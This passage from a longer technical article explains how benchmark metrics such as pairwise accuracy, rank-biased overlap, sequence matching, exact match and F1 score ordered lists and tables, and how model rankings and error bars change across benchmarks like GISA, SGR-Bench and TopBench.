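- If each list contains a different one of the two items, the lists disagree, because each puts its own item first.
- If one list contains both items and the other contains neither, nobody can tell, and the pair gets a fixed penalty. A neutral choice is one half.

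Under these rules, the short answer "P, Q" earns one point for putting P before Q and six for implicitly putting both ahead of R, S and T. It doesn't order R, S and T, so the three pairs among them earn half a point each, for a score of 8.5/10. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give the same score on average if the program added the three missing items to the end in random order.

The three rules give these scores on the running example:

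| Rule | Short | Swapped | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs shared by answer and reference | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All reference pairs | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Missing items count as last, penalty of one half | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The short answer drops from a tie for first place to last by a wide margin. The swapped answer scores the same under every rule because it has exactly the right items, and the rules differ only when the lists contain different items.

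Treating missing items as last makes sense for search results, where an item absent from the top ten does rank lower. It's hard to justify for a timeline, because a model that omits an event hasn't placed it last and shouldn't get credit for doing so. Even an empty answer would score 0.5 under these rules, so a benchmark would need a separate check for it.

### Invented items, duplicates and ties

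Under either of the first two rules, pairwise accuracy ignores items that aren't in the reference, so the padded answer scores 1.0 on both. The position of the invented items doesn't matter either, so "X, P, Q, R, S, T" also scores 1.0. Under the rules of Fagin and colleagues, X counts as wrongly placed ahead of all five real items, and the score falls to 10/15, or 0.67. A benchmark that uses pairwise accuracy to score answers that models have to search for therefore also needs F1 or IoU.

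Duplicates create a different problem, because the formula needs one position for each item. Suppose the correct order is P, Q, R, S, T and a model answers "P, Q, R, S, T, S, R, Q, P". A program that keeps each item's first position gives this answer 1.0, while one that overwrites it with each later position gives 0. Either program is easy to write by accident. Rejecting answers with duplicates, or counting each repeat as an error, would be safer than letting the score depend on which position the code happens to keep.

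The reference may impose an order on tied items, such as two words that appear equally often in a text, or two events that happened on the same day or in separate places with no known order. A model that gives the opposite order then loses credit for the pair without having made a mistake.

Suppose two of the five words in a frequency question are tied and a model gets the other nine pairs right. There are several reasonable scores for this flawless answer:

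- Leaving out the tied pair gives 9/9, or 1.0.
- Giving half credit for it gives 9.5/10, or 0.95.
- Using tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, and converting it with the formula above gives 0.97.
- Trusting the arbitrary order in the reference gives 1.0 or 0.9, depending on luck.

Leaving out tied pairs seems best for a benchmark, because a perfect answer should get full marks. The simplest solution is to write questions without ties, as Zhu and colleagues do with their tie-breaking columns.

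### Scoring order without counting pairs

Zhu and colleagues considered a different measure for their list questions, rank-biased overlap, which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced in 2010. It compares the top item of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. At each depth $d$ it takes the share of items that the two lists have in common, and it gives less weight to deeper comparisons:

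$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap R_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $R_d$ are the first $d$ items of the answer and the reference, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the chance that someone who has looked at one item goes on to the next. With $p=0.9$, the first five depths contain only 41% of the total weight, so two identical five-item lists would score 0.41 if the sum stopped there. The usual remedy is to assume the agreement at the last depth continues at every later depth.

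Rank-biased overlap handles missing and invented items without a special rule, because it only counts the items the two lists share down to each depth. Zhu and colleagues rejected it because models sometimes repeat items, which the measure can't handle properly. If the program counts each repeat as another match, "P, P" agrees fully with "P, Q" at a depth of two.

They chose sequence matching instead, using a standard tool in the Python programming language. The algorithm finds the longest unbroken run of items that appears in both lists. It sets that run aside and repeats the search on what comes before it and what comes after it. If $M$ is the total number of items it matches, the order score is

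$$\frac{2M}{|A|+|R|}$$

where $|A|$ and $|R|$ are the lengths of the two lists. Duplicates now have a modest and predictable cost. The answer "P, P, Q, R, S, T" has five matches and scores 10/11, or 0.91.

The next table compares the three measures on complete answers to the running example. Rank-biased overlap uses $p=0.9$ and assumes that agreement continues after the fifth item.

| Answer | Pairwise accuracy | Sequence matching | Rank-biased overlap |
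|---|---|---|---|
| First two items swapped | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Last two items swapped | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| First item moved to the end | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Last three items moved to the front | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| All items reversed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Like NDCG, rank-biased overlap weights the top of the list more heavily and gives a reversed list most of the marks. It's therefore a poor fit for timelines, even those without duplicates.

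The other two columns differ in how they score a misplaced item. Sequence matching gives 0.8 whether one item has moved by one place or by four, because it roughly counts how many items are out of place. Pairwise accuracy also counts how far they have moved. If a model gets one date wrong and puts an event at the wrong end of the timeline, sequence matching correctly treats that as one mistake. But the long move would mislead a reader more than a swap between neighbours, and only pairwise accuracy reflects that.

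Sequence matching can also miss some of the correct order, because it always takes the longest run first. If the reference is P, Q, R, S, T, U and the answer is "T, U, P, R, Q, S", the longest run is "T, U". Nothing comes before it in the answer or after it in the reference, so the search ends with two matches. Matching P, R and S, which are also in the right order, would have given three.

Zhu and colleagues intended F1 to measure the content of a list and sequence matching to measure its order, but the two scores aren't independent. For an answer without duplicates, F1 has the same formula as sequence matching, with the number of correct items in place of $M$. Sequence matching can't match more items than the lists share, so the order score can't exceed F1. The short answer has its two items in perfect order, but its order score is only 0.57, the same as its F1.

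In the published results, the order score closely follows F1. Across 16 systems, the average order score on list questions was 0.5 to 2.8 points below the average F1. Qwen3-Max scored highest on both, with 66.51 for F1 and 64.08 for order. Its order score is far from 100 mainly because its lists had missing or wrong items, and only slightly because it misplaced items. This is plausible, since every question states the sorting rule, which is easy to apply once the model has the items. To judge order alone, readers can look at the gap between the two scores or divide the order score by F1, which gives 96% for Qwen3-Max.

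### Another measure called pairwise accuracy

Researchers also use "pairwise accuracy" to mean how often a judge or scoring system prefers the better text in a pair, where one text is known or assumed to be better. This test doesn't require any model to produce an ordered list.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise accuracy to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Each pair has one stronger and one weaker paper, according to signals such as citations, conference decisions and reviewers' scores. The system reviews each paper separately, and the pair counts as correct if the weaker paper gets more comments. A tie counts as half. The best combination, the open-source reviewer OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, scored 83%. It averaged about 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones.

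The chance score is again 0.5. Ties get half credit, so a system that wrote ten comments on every paper would also score exactly 0.5. The ordering metric compares every item with every other, but Nguyen and colleagues never compare two strong papers or two weak ones. A score of 83% in their test therefore means that the system can usually separate the two groups, which is easier than putting all the papers in order.

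Nguyen and colleagues' method for estimating the margin of error applies to both measures. They resample papers rather than pairs, which gives a range of 73% to 91% around the 83% score. Each paper appears in many pairs, so one unusual paper can change many results, and treating the pairs as independent would make the score look more certain than it is. Similarly, a benchmark with 60 questions of nine items each has 2,160 pairs, but its margin of error should be estimated by resampling the 60 questions.

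## Partial credit or all-or-nothing scoring

Pairwise accuracy gives the swapped answer "Q, P, R, S, T" a score of 0.9, and exact match gives it 0. People who prefer exact match argue that a structured answer often works only as a whole, so partial credit makes a model look more useful than it is. For example, a budget with one wrong figure has the wrong total, and nobody can follow a schedule that puts the roof before the walls.

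The argument against all-or-nothing scoring is that it ignores how close an answer is to being correct. A table with one wrong cell and a table of nonsense both get 0. If a task is hard enough, nearly every answer gets 0, so the benchmark can't show which of two weak models is closer to succeeding.

### What happens to a table of 20 cells

Suppose a table has 20 cells and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. On average it gets a share $p$ of the cells right, but the whole table is right with probability $p^{20}$:

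| Cells right | Tables fully right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Partial credit can hide how often a model's tables contain errors. If each table has 20 cells and errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of cells right will make at least one error in 64% of its tables. All-or-nothing scoring counts those tables as wrong, but it can miss large differences between weaker models. A model that gets 70% of cells right is much better than one that gets 50% right, yet both would probably score 0 on a test of 100 such tables.

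With 100 tables, neither score is clearly better at telling apart two strong models, one that gets 98% of cells right and one that gets 99%. The strict score widens the gap between them from one point to 15, since the share of perfect tables rises from 67% to 82%, but the random variation in the score grows by about the same factor.

Real errors aren't independent, so a reader can't work out from the cell score alone how many tables are usable. Suppose a model gets 95% of cells right. If all its errors fall in the same few tables, 95% of its tables could be perfect, but none would be if every table had one error.

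### Why steady progress can look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the answer has $L$ tokens, then roughly

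$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L}\qquad\text{expected number of wrong tokens}\approx L(1-p)$$

As models grow, $p$ rises smoothly. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, but exact match stays near 0 over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply, as in the table above.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. It applied different scores to the same outputs from GPT-3 models of several sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger test set also showed that the small models' exact-match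 scores were low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong score for multiple choice.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, and they don't claim that sudden abilities are impossible.

One criticism is that their smooth metric doesn't track the result people want, which makes a smooth curve much less informative. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one token away from the right answer, but it is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task.

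Other critics found jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already rescored three tasks with metrics that give credit for partly matching text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that scores on these metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, can give 0 to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference.

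That answer doesn't cover the results in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which followed three models through training. Performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks still jumped under continuous scores based on the probabilities the models gave to the options.

Berti and colleagues also describe newer work that partly reconciles the two sides. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs mostly failed and others mostly succeeded, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but the difference between failed and successful runs was large. In related experiments on a larger language model, the split also appeared under a continuous score. But Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transitions across thousands of public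 models on twelve benchmarks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The arithmetic is sound, so a sudden rise in a strict score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. But for someone who needs complete tables, a model is much more useful when the share of perfect tables rises from 1% to 82%, even if the model improved gradually.

### Two benchmarks scored both ways

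LongBench Pro gives partial credit on most of its tasks. On the questions that Chen and colleagues class as Extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 46 models, 50.77 out of 100. On the same questions, its Pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts is completely correct) was 10.68%.

Completely correct answers therefore contributed at most 10.68 of the 50.77 points, and partly correct answers contributed the rest. The model fully solves far fewer than half of these questions, even though it scores 50.77.

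The low Pass@3 is partly a result of how the questions were selected, however. A question counts as Extreme if at most one of five strong models answered it correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five. The partial scores are also useful for comparing models. They range from about 15 to 51 on the Extreme questions, while the highest Pass@3 is below 11. Chen and colleagues accept that partial credit separates models better but doesn't fully show how hard the benchmark is.

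SSI-Bench, the benchmark in *Thinking in Structures*, allows a closer comparison because it scores the same orderings in both ways. Each of its 1,000 questions shows photographs of a structure, such as a bridge or a roof, and asks the model to put three or four parts, or groups of parts, in order by a property such as height or length. These are some of the results:

| | Whole order right | Pairs in the right order |
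|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12.85% | 50.00% |
| GLM-4.5V | 21.40% | 60.43% |
| GLM-4.6V | 22.20% | 60.02% |
| GPT-4o | 22.60% | 58.33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.10% | 65.85% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 29.50% | 65.15% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 33.60% | 66.73% |
| Humans | 91.60% | 96.73% |

Gemini-3-Flash ranks first among the 31 models on both whole orders and pairs, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro swap second and third place. GPT-4o falls from 7th on whole orders to 13th on pairs, while GLM-4.5V rises from 12th to 7th and overtakes GLM-4.6V as the best open model. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise. GPT-4o leads GLM-4.5V by only 12 questions on whole orders, and the margin of error on each score is about 2.6 points either way.

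The paper attributes this to some middling models getting many comparisons right but missing one difficult comparison in each question. The averages partly fit this explanation. On the questions it didn't get fully right, GLM-4.5V still ordered about 50% of the pairs correctly, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

But those figures also support strict scoring. A random order that isn't fully right gets 43% of its pairs right on average. Even Gemini-3-Flash gets only 50% of pairs right on the questions it fails, so most of its failures aren't near misses. Guessing would earn most of its pairwise score of 66.73%, so that score overstates how well it does the task.

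The height questions show how partial credit can reveal differences that the strict score misses. Four models each got exactly 10 of the 105 questions right, where each question has four parts to order. But their pairwise scores were 63.65% for GLM-4.6V, 56.98% for Llama-4-Scout, 54.29% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 52.22% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. GLM-4.6V is clearly better than chance at judging which parts are higher, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score could easily come from guessing.

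### Rules that give some credit, but less

A benchmark can also give partly correct answers less than proportional credit. Vietnam's national school-leaving exam has scored some questions this way since 2025. Each of these questions has four true-or-false statements, and getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. Three right answers therefore earn half the marks instead of three quarters.

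*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on these exams. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly and got all four right on 81.0% of the questions. Independent errors would have left about 74% of the questions fully correct, so its errors were somewhat clustered within questions. It earned 0.884 points per question under the official rule and 0.926 under proportional credit. On the 2025 history exam, switching from proportional credit to the official rule lowered it from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th.

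The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 93.5% of statements correctly, slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B, but earned 0.881 points per question, slightly fewer than Qwen, because its errors were spread over more questions.

Correct answers that cluster in the same question may not always deserve extra credit. On one biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed string of answers, chosen without reading the questions, each got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions and scored 1.75 points. The fixed string got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and scored 2.35. The fixed string scored higher because it happened to get every statement right on two questions, while the model got half right on one question and was nearly right on the other three. Luck can easily have this effect with only four questions, so a rule of this kind needs a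 fairly large test.

*SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanning probe microscopy, gives partial credit on questions with several correct options. A model's score is the fraction of the correct options it selects, or 0 if it selects any wrong option. If the five-item example were scored this way, ignoring order, the short answer "P, Q" would get 0.4 and the padded answer would get 0.

This makes guessing much less worthwhile. If P and Q are certain, adding a third item raises the expected score only if that item is more than 67% likely to be right, compared with 25% under IoU. The rule suits a reader who can look up missing items but can't easily spot false ones. But it gives a list with one wrong item the same 0 as a list with nothing right.

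Comparing a strict score with a lenient one can also show what kind of mistake models make. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skills, first scored its multiple-answer case questions by exact match, then rescored them with half credit for incomplete selections. Every model's score clearly rose. The paper concludes that the models missed correct options more often than they chose wrong ones.

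### Which score suits which use

If a person will correct the output, partial credit is usually the better guide. Suppose checking a cell takes one minute and fixing a wrong one takes five more. A 20-cell table takes 20 minutes to check even if it's perfect. Checking and fixing it takes 25 minutes on average if 95% of cells are right, and 30 minutes if 90% are. The all-or-nothing score, the share of perfect tables, drops from 36% to 12%, which greatly exaggerates the difference in work. A cell score can also mislead if some errors are much harder to find or fix than others.

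If software will use the output directly, the score should count the unit the software uses. A program that runs a schedule from start to finish needs every step to be right, so exact match on the whole schedule fits. A program that imports a product catalogue can use each correct row even if others are wrong, so the share of correct rows is more informative than the share of perfect tables.

Pass@3 is relevant if the software can check whether an answer is correct, for example by running a test, and request another attempt if it isn't. Without such a check, a correct answer among three attempts is of little use because the software can't identify it.

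In training, an all-or-nothing reward is no help when every attempt scores 0, so it becomes much more practical as the model improves and this happens less often. If a model gets 80% of cells right and makes eight attempts at a 20-cell table, all eight contain a mistake 91% of the time, assuming independent errors, compared with 3% of the time if it gets 95% of cells right.

A reward that gives partial credit can help even when the goal is a high exact-match score. It helped the small search agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained with F1 as the reward.

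A strict reward also encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", declining to answer is never the best strategy. Likewise, under exact match, a blank cell already makes the whole table wrong, so the model loses nothing by inventing a value. Under IoU or the rule in *SPM-Bench*, leaving the cell blank can be better.

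## Whether models change places when the metric changes

The top-scoring answer to the running example depends on the metric. The reference is P, Q, R, S, T. The short answer lists only P and Q, the swapped answer puts Q before P, and the padded answer adds five wrong items to the correct list.

| Metric | Short | Swapped | Padded | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
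| SubEM, whole reference | 0 | 0 | 1 | Padded |
| SubEM, share of reference items | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | Swapped and padded |
| IoU | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 | Swapped |
| F1 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.67 | Swapped |
| NDCG@5, linear gains | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1 | Padded |
| Pairwise accuracy, shared pairs | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | Short and padded |
| Pairwise accuracy, all reference pairs | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | Padded |

The padded answer scores highest on metrics that don't penalize extra items. The swapped answer scores highest on metrics that penalize extra items but ignore order. The short answer never ranks first alone, and it ties for first only when the metric excludes the items it missed.

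These answers are extreme cases because each contains only one kind of mistake. A real system makes many kinds over hundreds of questions, and their effects could cancel out in the average. Three benchmarks from 2026, GISA (February), TopBench (April) and SGR-Bench (May), show how much they cancel out, because each scores the same outputs in several ways. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results below show the effect of the metrics but are of little use for judging which model is best now.

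### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and there are $n$ systems without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two metrics put the systems in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. We calculated the correlations in this table from the published averages, giving tied systems the same rank.

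| Benchmark | Questions | Metrics compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISA, 16 systems | Sets | Exact match and F1 | 0.55 |
| GISA | Lists | Exact match and F1 | 0.82 |
| GISA | Lists | F1 and order score | 0.99 |
| GISA | Tables | Exact match and row F1 | 0.86 |
| GISA | Tables | Exact match and item F1 | 0.80 |
| GISA | Tables | Row F1 and item F1 | 0.95 |
| *SGR-Bench*, 11 systems | Goal-oriented | Row F1 and item F1 | 0.68 |
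| *SGR-Bench* | Goal-oriented | Item F1 and pairwise accuracy | 0.90 |
| *SGR-Bench* | Goal-oriented | Row F1 and pairwise accuracy | 0.57 |
| *TopBench*, 9 models | Rankings | NDCG and Kendall's tau | 0.93 |

Most of the correlations are high, so the metrics broadly agree. The 0.99 is nearly guaranteed, because GISA's order score can't exceed F1. The low values are more interesting, but we can't tell from a correlation of 0.55 whether a few systems moved a long way or all of them moved a little, or how much of the movement is chance.

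### Complete answers and partly right ones

These are the GISA scores for sets and tables. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers, and "low" and "high" are settings for how much it reasons.

| System | Set EM | Set F1 | Table EM | Table row F1 | Table item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 28.00 | 64.86 | 13.04 | 49.92 | 65.17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.00 | 60.87 | 9.49 | 47.85 | 63.71 |
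| Qwen3-Max | 30.00 | 63.45 | 10.67 | 48.48 | 66.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 22.00 | 62.66 | 8.70 | 47.01 | 66.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 28.00 | 63.82 | 7.11 | 45.93 | 64.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.00 | 62.70 | 9.49 | 43.04 | 60.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28.00 | 61.71 | 7.91 | 45.19 | 61.23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.00 | 59.44 | 8.30 | 43.97 | 61.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 28.00 | 60.79 | 6.32 | 43.44 | 62.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.00 | 52.00 | 6.72 | 44.14 | 62.24 |
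| Seed-1.8 | 32.00 | 56.77 | 6.32 | 38.49 | 57.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.00 | 52.37 | 4.35 | 28.32 | 43.93 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 14.00 | 63.03 | 3.56 | 36.78 | 56.47 |
| Google Search AI Mode | 20.00 | 46.34 | 5.53 | 31.15 | 50.79 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro Search | 20.00 | 47.04 | 3.95 | 34.76 | 49.05 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 4.00 | 38.70 | 4.74 | 29.59 | 45.61 |

For answers that are sets, Seed-1.8 ranks first by exact match but 11th by F1, while OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research ranks 15th by exact match and 4th by F1. Without these two models, the rank correlation between exact match and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.84.

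The averages show what kind of answers the two systems give. There are 50 set questions, so Seed-1.8 got 16 exactly right and o4-mini got 7. An exactly right answer has an F1 of 100, which makes it possible to work out the average F1 of the rest:

$$\text{Seed-1.8: }\frac{50\times 56.77-16\times 100}{34}\approx 36\qquad \text{o4-mini: }\frac{50\times 63.03-7\times 100}{43}\approx 57$$

Seed-1.8 tends either to get the whole set or to miss much of it, while the other system rarely gets the whole set but usually gets a larger part of it. The reference sets contain about 17 items on average, and an answer that misses only one of 17 would have an F1 of 97 and an exact match of 0. An average F1 of 57 means that most of o4-mini's failures weren't that close.

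Some of its exact-match failures may be due to formatting more than searching. Zhu and colleagues found many formatting errors in its final answers, and an extra line can make an exact match fail while hardly changing F1.

The two systems' profiles differ across question types. On the 48 list questions, Seed-1.8 ranks higher by F1 (7th) than by exact match (tied for 11th), the opposite of its result on sets. On tables it is 10th or 11th by every metric. The other system's results on tables fit its result on sets, since it is last by exact match and 12th by both F1 scores, but on lists it is about 10th by both metrics. If Seed-1.8 generally gave either complete or poor answers, the pattern should have appeared on more than one question type.

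### Correct cells, correct rows and correct order

On GISA's tables, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking leads on exact match and row F1, and Qwen3-Max leads on item F1. Qwen3-Max got slightly more individual cells right, but its errors were spread across more rows and tables. GPT-5.2's rank changes more, from a tie for third on exact match to 10th on both F1 scores, so its tables were more often either entirely correct or far from correct.

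*SGR-Bench* has 50 problems, each worded in two ways. The constraint-guided wording spells out the steps of the search, and the goal-oriented wording only states what the user wants to know. On the goal-oriented tasks, three metrics have three different leaders:

| System | Row F1 | Item F1 | Pairwise order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 43.33 | 51.14 | 62.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.26 | 64.15 | 89.90 |
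| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.78 | 65.29 | 90.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.28 | 45.17 | 72.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.09 | 68.10 | 87.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.50 | 58.41 | 81.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.92 | 61.70 | 90.91 |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 18.18 | 28.27 | 27.27 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.12 | 29.50 | 42.42 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9.42 | 30.15 | 45.45 |
| Google Search AI Mode | 3.31 | 13.01 | 36.36 |

GLM-5.1 leads on item F1 but is fifth on row F1. A manual audit of 156 failed runs suggests why. In 8 of GLM-5.1's 19 failures, the main error was using the wrong criterion, such as a wrong field definition or time window. This error can make one column wrong in every row, so that no row is fully correct. Across all systems, runs with this error averaged 52.5% on item F1 and only 7.3% on row F1.

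A second common error is searching the wrong part of a website, such as the wrong region or set of records. Runs with this error averaged 38.7% on item F1 and 19.2% on row F1, because their answers left out whole rows or included rows that didn't belong. This was the main error in 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 failures, but the model still has the best order score because missing rows don't lower that score.

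OpenAI Deep Research's row F1 is only eight points below its item F1, compared with 32 points for GLM-5.1, so the rows it found were usually correct throughout. The paper suggests that commercial research products may be better at assembling complete rows, but this doesn't hold for all of them, since Gemini Deep Research scores 9.42 on rows and 30.15 on items. The reason for OpenAI Deep Research's small gap is still a guess, because the audit covers only systems that record their steps, and the commercial products didn't.

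Pairwise accuracy correlates much more strongly with item F1 (0.90) than with row F1 (0.57). A row with one wrong value still counts toward pairwise accuracy and usually adds to item F1, but it adds nothing to row F1. For systems at the bottom of the table, pairwise accuracy also mostly measures whether they found anything. In one task with eight reference rows, Seed-2.0 Pro returned only one row, so its pairwise accuracy was 0.

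### Finding items and ordering them

*TopBench* lets us compare NDCG with Kendall's tau, the rescaled form of pairwise accuracy. It has 104 queries that require a ranking, such as a list of the customers likely to produce the largest insurance claims. Tau covers only the candidates that the model matched to the reference.

| Model | Recall | NDCG | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.533 | 0.505 | 0.274 |
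| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 0.539 | 0.505 | 0.215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.524 | 0.496 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.498 | 0.462 | 0.180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.456 | 0.415 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.429 | 0.410 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.307 | 0.279 | 0.056 |

Two small models trained specifically for tables scored close to 0 on everything. Including them raises the correlation between NDCG and tau from 0.86 for the seven models above to 0.93 for all nine.

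NDCG and recall rank these models in the same order, except that Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct swap first and second place. When models often miss about half the right candidates, NDCG depends more on finding those candidates than on putting them in the best order.

Tau separates the two leaders more clearly than NDCG, where they differ by 0.0001. Their tau scores are 0.274 and 0.215, which correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 0.64 and 0.61. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking falls from fourth on NDCG to sixth on tau because it returned more of the right candidates than GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Thinking but ordered them slightly worse. Even the best of these orderings is only moderately better than chance, which would give a pairwise accuracy of 0.5.

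The F1 and NDCG scores in *TopBench* come from different queries, so comparing them would mix the effect of the metric with the effect of the questions. The F1 scores come from 110 filtering queries, which ask for every candidate that meets a condition. On these queries, Qwen3-Instruct scores slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on recall (0.440 to 0.437) but lower on F1 (0.278 to 0.383). It seems to have returned many more wrong candidates, which lower F1 but not recall.

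### How much of a gap is noise

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have written. Another 50 set questions of the same kind would give somewhat different scores, even if the models and metrics stayed the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to estimate this uncertainty. For a right-or-wrong metric with an average score of $s$ over $n$ questions, the standard error is

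$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Seed-1.8 scores 32% on exact match over 50 questions, which gives a standard error of 6.6 points and an interval from 19% to 45%. Twelve of the other 15 systems score within that interval. Seed-1.8 leads Qwen3-Max by two points, which is one question.

This formula gives too wide an interval for a metric with partial credit, such as F1, because those scores usually vary less than scores of only 0 and 1. It is still useful when a paper publishes only averages, because the true standard error can't be much larger than the formula's estimate unless the questions are related to one another.

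A comparison between two systems on the same questions can be more precise. Some questions are hard for everyone, and Miller recommends removing that shared variation by subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question. If the two systems' question scores have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

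If two systems each score about 30% on the same 50 questions, their scores must differ by about 18 points for the 95% confidence interval on the difference to exclude zero, treating the two sets of results as independent samples. If the systems' per-question results have a correlation of 0.5, a difference of about 13 points is enough. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), which tests agents on sets of 50 questions, warns that exact-match gaps below about 10 points may not be significant.

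The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. A program draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the paired version, which uses the same redrawn questions for every method. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It helps with rankings, though, because the program can also count how often each system comes first.

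*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) redrew the tasks in its test suite 10,000 times. The model with the highest average came first in 52% of the redraws, and the runner-up in 42%. Leaving out one task changed those shares to 27% and 67%. A leaderboard of averages alone would have shown one clear winner in each case.

Several things can make the uncertainty larger than a simple calculation suggests:

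- **Related questions.** The two wordings of each *SGR-Bench* problem have the same answer, so its 100 tasks don't give as much information as 100 separate problems. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. A bootstrap should redraw the pairs and keep both wordings together.
- **Variation between runs.** On 40 GISA questions, Qwen3-Max's success rate rose from 8.90% for one attempt to 22.22% when any of 16 attempts could count. Which questions it gets exactly right therefore depends partly on luck, and averaging several runs would reduce that part of the noise.
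- **Many comparisons.** GISA's 16 systems form 120 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about six pairs on average.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six similar models on the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time, but only three did after a correction for the number of tests. For one of those three, significance depended on which of two reasonable methods the analysis used.

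*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

### Which reversals hold up

The best test of a reversal would use both systems' scores on every question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, runs paired tests when those scores are available and unpaired tests when only averages are public. Even then, the averages partly limit what the paired result could be.

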